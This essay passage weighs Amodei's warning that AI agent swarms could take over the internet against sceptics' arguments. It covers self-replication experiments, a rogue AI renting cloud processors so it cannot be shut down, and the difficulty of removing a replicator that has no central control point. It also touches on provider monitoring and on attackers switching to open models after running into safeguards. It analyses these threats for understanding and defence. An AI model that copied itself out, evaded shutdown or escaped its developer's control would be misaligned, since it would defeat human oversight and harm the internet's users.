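Amodei heads a company that sells the technology he is warning about. Alarming claims can advertise a product's power, and rules that slow the whole industry can protect leading companies from newer competitors. He acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of both hype and regulatory capture. But in the essay he commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, whether or not its rivals do the same. Security companies have commercial interests too, but those interests don't predict their opinions very well. Notch's company sells protection against attacks, and so does Doppel, whose co-founder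 thinks swarms are already dangerous.

### Many systems, few suppliers

Numa Dhamani told Sabin that the internet's variety makes a complete takeover nearly impossible, even for AI agents. A weakness in one maker's camera doesn't help an attacker break into another maker's server, so the attacker would have to keep finding new ways in.

The size of past botnets supports her. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese news article about Amodei's warning, reports that Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and peaked at over 600,000. In March 2026 the US Justice Department, together with authorities in Germany and Canada, moved against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. That is well under 1% of the billions of devices online. The botnets didn't give their operators control of routing, because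 a home Wi-Fi router doesn't exchange BGP routes with other networks. But the operators had used them to launch hundreds of thousands of attacks, so a botnet can do real harm with a tiny share of the internet's devices.

Rahul Madduluri, the co-founder of Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms of agents could cause many billions of dollars in damage today, because compromising just a few widely used software providers would have effects worldwide. The variety Dhamani describes offers little protection against this, since very different organisations can depend on the same supplier. CrowdStrike's faulty update was an accident, but it showed how far such damage can spread.

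Madduluri's prediction has the best support of those involving great damage, because something like it has already happened. The hard step would be getting access, since CrowdStrike's own staff sent out the faulty update, whereas a swarm would have to get into such a supplier and stay unnoticed long enough to use its access. His claim that swarms could do this today is harder to assess. Nobody is known to have done it on that scale with AI, but that may be because the groups most able to try prefer spying or ransom.

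Jack Nelson, the head of security at the software company Ivanti, puts more weight on the number of agents. He thinks a swarm doesn't have to be perfect, because thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. In September, researchers at Google and Anthropic did describe new cases of criminals and state hackers automating their attacks with swarms. But numbers help much less if the discovery of one careless agent exposes the rest, and GPT-6 Astra's middling score for evasion in Irregular's tests suggests that this is a real weakness. "Meaningful disruption" could also refer to almost any reach and duration, and few people would disagree with him if he means small, brief disruption.

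### Where the agents would run

The sceptics have a stronger case on hardware. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, told CBS News that people couldn't unplug a leading model once it was in use, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, a former security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, pointed out that such models need machines that are "functionally supercomputers" and exist almost only in data centres. Johnson reports that Tait saw zero chance of Anthropic's most capable models copying themselves out and running in the wild.

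John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, similarly told Ortutay that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host the smartest current models. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also reports experts' concern that copying a model's hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would generate a lot of suspicious traffic.

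Rob T. Lee told Sabin that the cost of computing creates "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", whichever kind of model attackers use. The provider of a commercial model can watch attackers and cut them off, while those who use a freely downloadable model have to pay for the computing power.

Providers do sometimes cut attackers off. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and others that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but it can cover only the misuse Anthropic detected. According to Sabin, Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said that attackers who ran into Claude's safeguards moved to open models in a number of cases. Closing an account may therefore interrupt an attack without ending it.

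A provider also has to know that something is wrong. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran the agents on its own computers and could have switched them off at any time, but it took eight days to notice the break-in. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency, told Johnson that companies can do more to monitor agents and limit their permissions, though this somewhat reduces speed and capability. The leash Lee describes depends on companies accepting that tradeoff.

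Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, worries about agents that leave their developer's computers. He told Ortutay that an AI system could arrange with a cloud provider to run on its processors. The developer could then no longer turn it off, and the provider would either be getting paid or not know the system was there. The system could then spread by hacking more hardware or finding money to pay for it.

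Renting machines would answer Thickstun's objection for a few copies, because cloud companies already own the right hardware. Renting is a less convincing answer for a swarm that could seize much of the internet. Every rented processor has an owner who can stop the service if a payment fails or the police ask, so the swarm would have to keep many owners satisfied or unaware. A closed model such as Claude, unlike a freely downloadable one, would also first have to get its own files out of its developer's systems.

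### Smaller models on cheaper machines

Thickstun told Ortutay in September that takeover fears would feel more realistic if there were evidence that models could replicate themselves on other systems. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) had already described some evidence, from a laboratory study, in the newsletter *Import AI 467*. In the study, an agent given ready-made copying tools broke into another system and copied itself about 37% of the time.

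On 12 October, Anthropic published experiments on the hosting problem. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether small models, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, could spread across cheap household devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and more of them require more computing power.) The models could complete many of the separate tasks involved in replication, but they made mistakes when combining them. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested.

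GLM-5.2, the freely downloadable model that Hugging Face used to analyse a break-in to its systems, replicated itself from start to finish in tests, as did stronger models. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The tests were simplified, and Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the researchers had removed some security steps.

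Ciaran Martin was unimpressed, as he had been in September. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes him as saying that running a small model on cheap TVs didn't amount to a security crisis. He called the work an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) might be hard to contain if it could improvise ways into new devices and didn't rely on any central service.

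The experiments weaken the hosting argument but don't refute it. An attacker whose agents ran on hijacked devices would pay for neither the model nor the computing, so the constraint Lee describes would no longer apply. The agents' ability to work out how to use unfamiliar hardware also weakens Dhamani's objection a little, because ordinary malware runs only on the kinds of device its author prepared for. But these experiments used small models, whereas the models that took over AISI's hardest cyber range run in data centres. No published test shows a single system with both GPT-6 Astra's skill and the ability to run independently on a device like a TV box.

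That gap may shrink. Small models keep improving, and Anthropic also suggests that they might find ways to reach the processors in data centres. But a data centre's owner has far more reason than a TV's owner to find out why a machine is busy.

A replicator of this kind would also be slow. Zhou and Freeman expect its numbers might take days to double. Mirai infected its first 65,000 devices in one day. If it started from a single device, that took about 16 doublings, or one every hour and a half. At three days per doubling, the same growth would take about seven weeks. Defenders would have much longer to notice it, but only if they were monitoring household devices, which hardly anyone does.

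Whether the outbreak grew would depend on how quickly people removed the copies. Suppose each copy succeeds in 37% of its attempts to make another, as in the study Clark described. If each copy gets only two attempts before somebody removes it, it produces 0.74 new copies on average and the outbreak dies out. With three attempts, it produces 1.11 and the outbreak grows. A fairly small improvement in detection can therefore turn a growing outbreak into a shrinking one.

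The sceptics' argument about the computing power needed for hosting is strong against a swarm of leading models that copy themselves across the internet, but it hardly applies to criminals who use such a model for a week to help write ordinary malware. Sabin mentions a worm that researchers at the security company Calif built with help from AI models. It could take over people's WeChat accounts and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking anything. A botnet made this way couldn't improvise in the way Li fears, but it would cost as little to run as any other.

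### Who would remove it

Zhou and Freeman write that a replicator would be hard to stop because it has no central point to shut off. Police usually disable a botnet through the machines that send it commands. If there are no such machines, somebody might have to clean the infected devices one by one, much as technicians had to repair computers individually after CrowdStrike's update crashed them.

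RAND has studied how a government might respond to something on that scale. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior national security advisers. They had to work out what a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents meant and recommend a response.

The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI system, so they thought it vital to identify the attacker quickly. Many considered existing capabilities inadequate. Some thought an effective response to a rogue AI system might be nearly impossible because the agents in the scenario had already spread so widely. The participants asked for faster analysis, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan written before a crisis.

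The exercise assumed that the attack would happen and spread, so it provides no evidence about how likely either is. It does help in judging how long a disruption might last, because it suggests that senior officials could lose time over who was behind the attack and why, which engineers often don't need to know to fix the problem. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom's provider could withdraw the false YouTube route without establishing anyone's motives. But removing a botnet spread over many countries may take the police of several governments, which might not agree on whom they were fighting.

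### An internet that banks abandon

By contrast, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil predicts in *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity* (2026) that banks will have disconnected themselves from the internet within two years, perhaps less. She guesses that the energy grid will need to follow. She worries more about organised criminals using large numbers of AI agents to imitate voices, break into regional banks and empty accounts at scale than about AI killing everyone. She doesn't believe the stories in which that happens after people hand AI the financial system, the power grid and the weapons, because, she argues, agents make too many mistakes and break too many rules for people to trust them that far.

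In O'Neil's scenario, banks would stop offering online banking because it had become too dangerous, and people would have to walk to a branch to get cash. Every route could still be correct and every network reachable, so engineers would have no false route to withdraw. Service would return only when the banks judged it safe, which could take far longer than any routing failure on record has lasted.

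The NCSC's report of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks fits the first half of O'Neil's argument. The second half is much less certain, because a bank that left the internet would risk losing its customers to one that stayed. Most banks would presumably first try delaying transfers, limiting their size or spending more on security. O'Neil doesn't estimate how large the losses would have to be before leaving was cheaper. Disconnecting also wouldn't make the banks or the grid safe. One of her readers pointed out that the malicious software Stuxnet attacked Iranian uranium enrichment plants that had no internet connection.

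O'Neil's prediction is much easier to check than Amodei's because she gives a date and an event anyone can observe. By September 2028, it will be obvious whether banks have gone offline.

### What a forecaster's record is worth

People who dismissed bold claims about AI have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

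Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

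Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders expected in six months took between six and 18. Stretching Amodei's range of six to twelve months in the same way gives a date between March 2027 and September 2029.

That calculation gives Amodei too much credit, because the rule comes mostly from forecasts of what AI can do. While a mathematics score depends on the model and the problems, an internet takeover would also depend on which suppliers companies share, how carriers filter their neighbours' routes and how fast people remove an intruder. Todd's own comparison gives reason for caution, because most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, although many of them were badly wrong about mathematics.

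AI's effects on the outside world can also arrive earlier than forecasters expect. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. But revenue grew because millions of customers wanted the product, whereas a botnet or an outage would have to grow while network operators, software makers and the police tried to stop it.

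Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress in hacking. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was close on most benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. This is a good reason to doubt anyone who expects agents' skill to level off soon. It is a weaker reason to doubt Dhamani or Lee, who base their skepticism on how varied the internet is and the cost of running a swarm.

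Skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) raises this problem for AI forecasters, which now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Researchers still need to learn how far that success extends to less ordinary questions, such as conditional ones about what would follow if some other event happened first. Amodei's forecast is conditional because it concerns what a swarm could do if models become more capable and stay as misaligned as they were in July. Researchers also can't score anyone's record of predicting takeovers, because none has happened.

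The sceptics have no scored record of predicting takeovers either. They know how organisations defend their systems, which Amodei leaves out, and their arguments about the variety of the internet have held up well. They are less reliable when they call something impossible. Tait's "zero" and Thickstun's "completely unrealistic" both depend on capable models needing a lot of hardware, and small models are improving quickly. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, was more careful. Geo News quotes her as saying that nobody knows yet how likely AI models are to spread by themselves, and that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

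Amodei and his critics could narrow their dispute by agreeing on a numerical forecast that could prove either side wrong. The four botnets that police targeted in March had infected about 3 million devices. The forecast could be, for example, that AI agents will control 30 million devices by September 2027 and still control most of them a month after police act against them.
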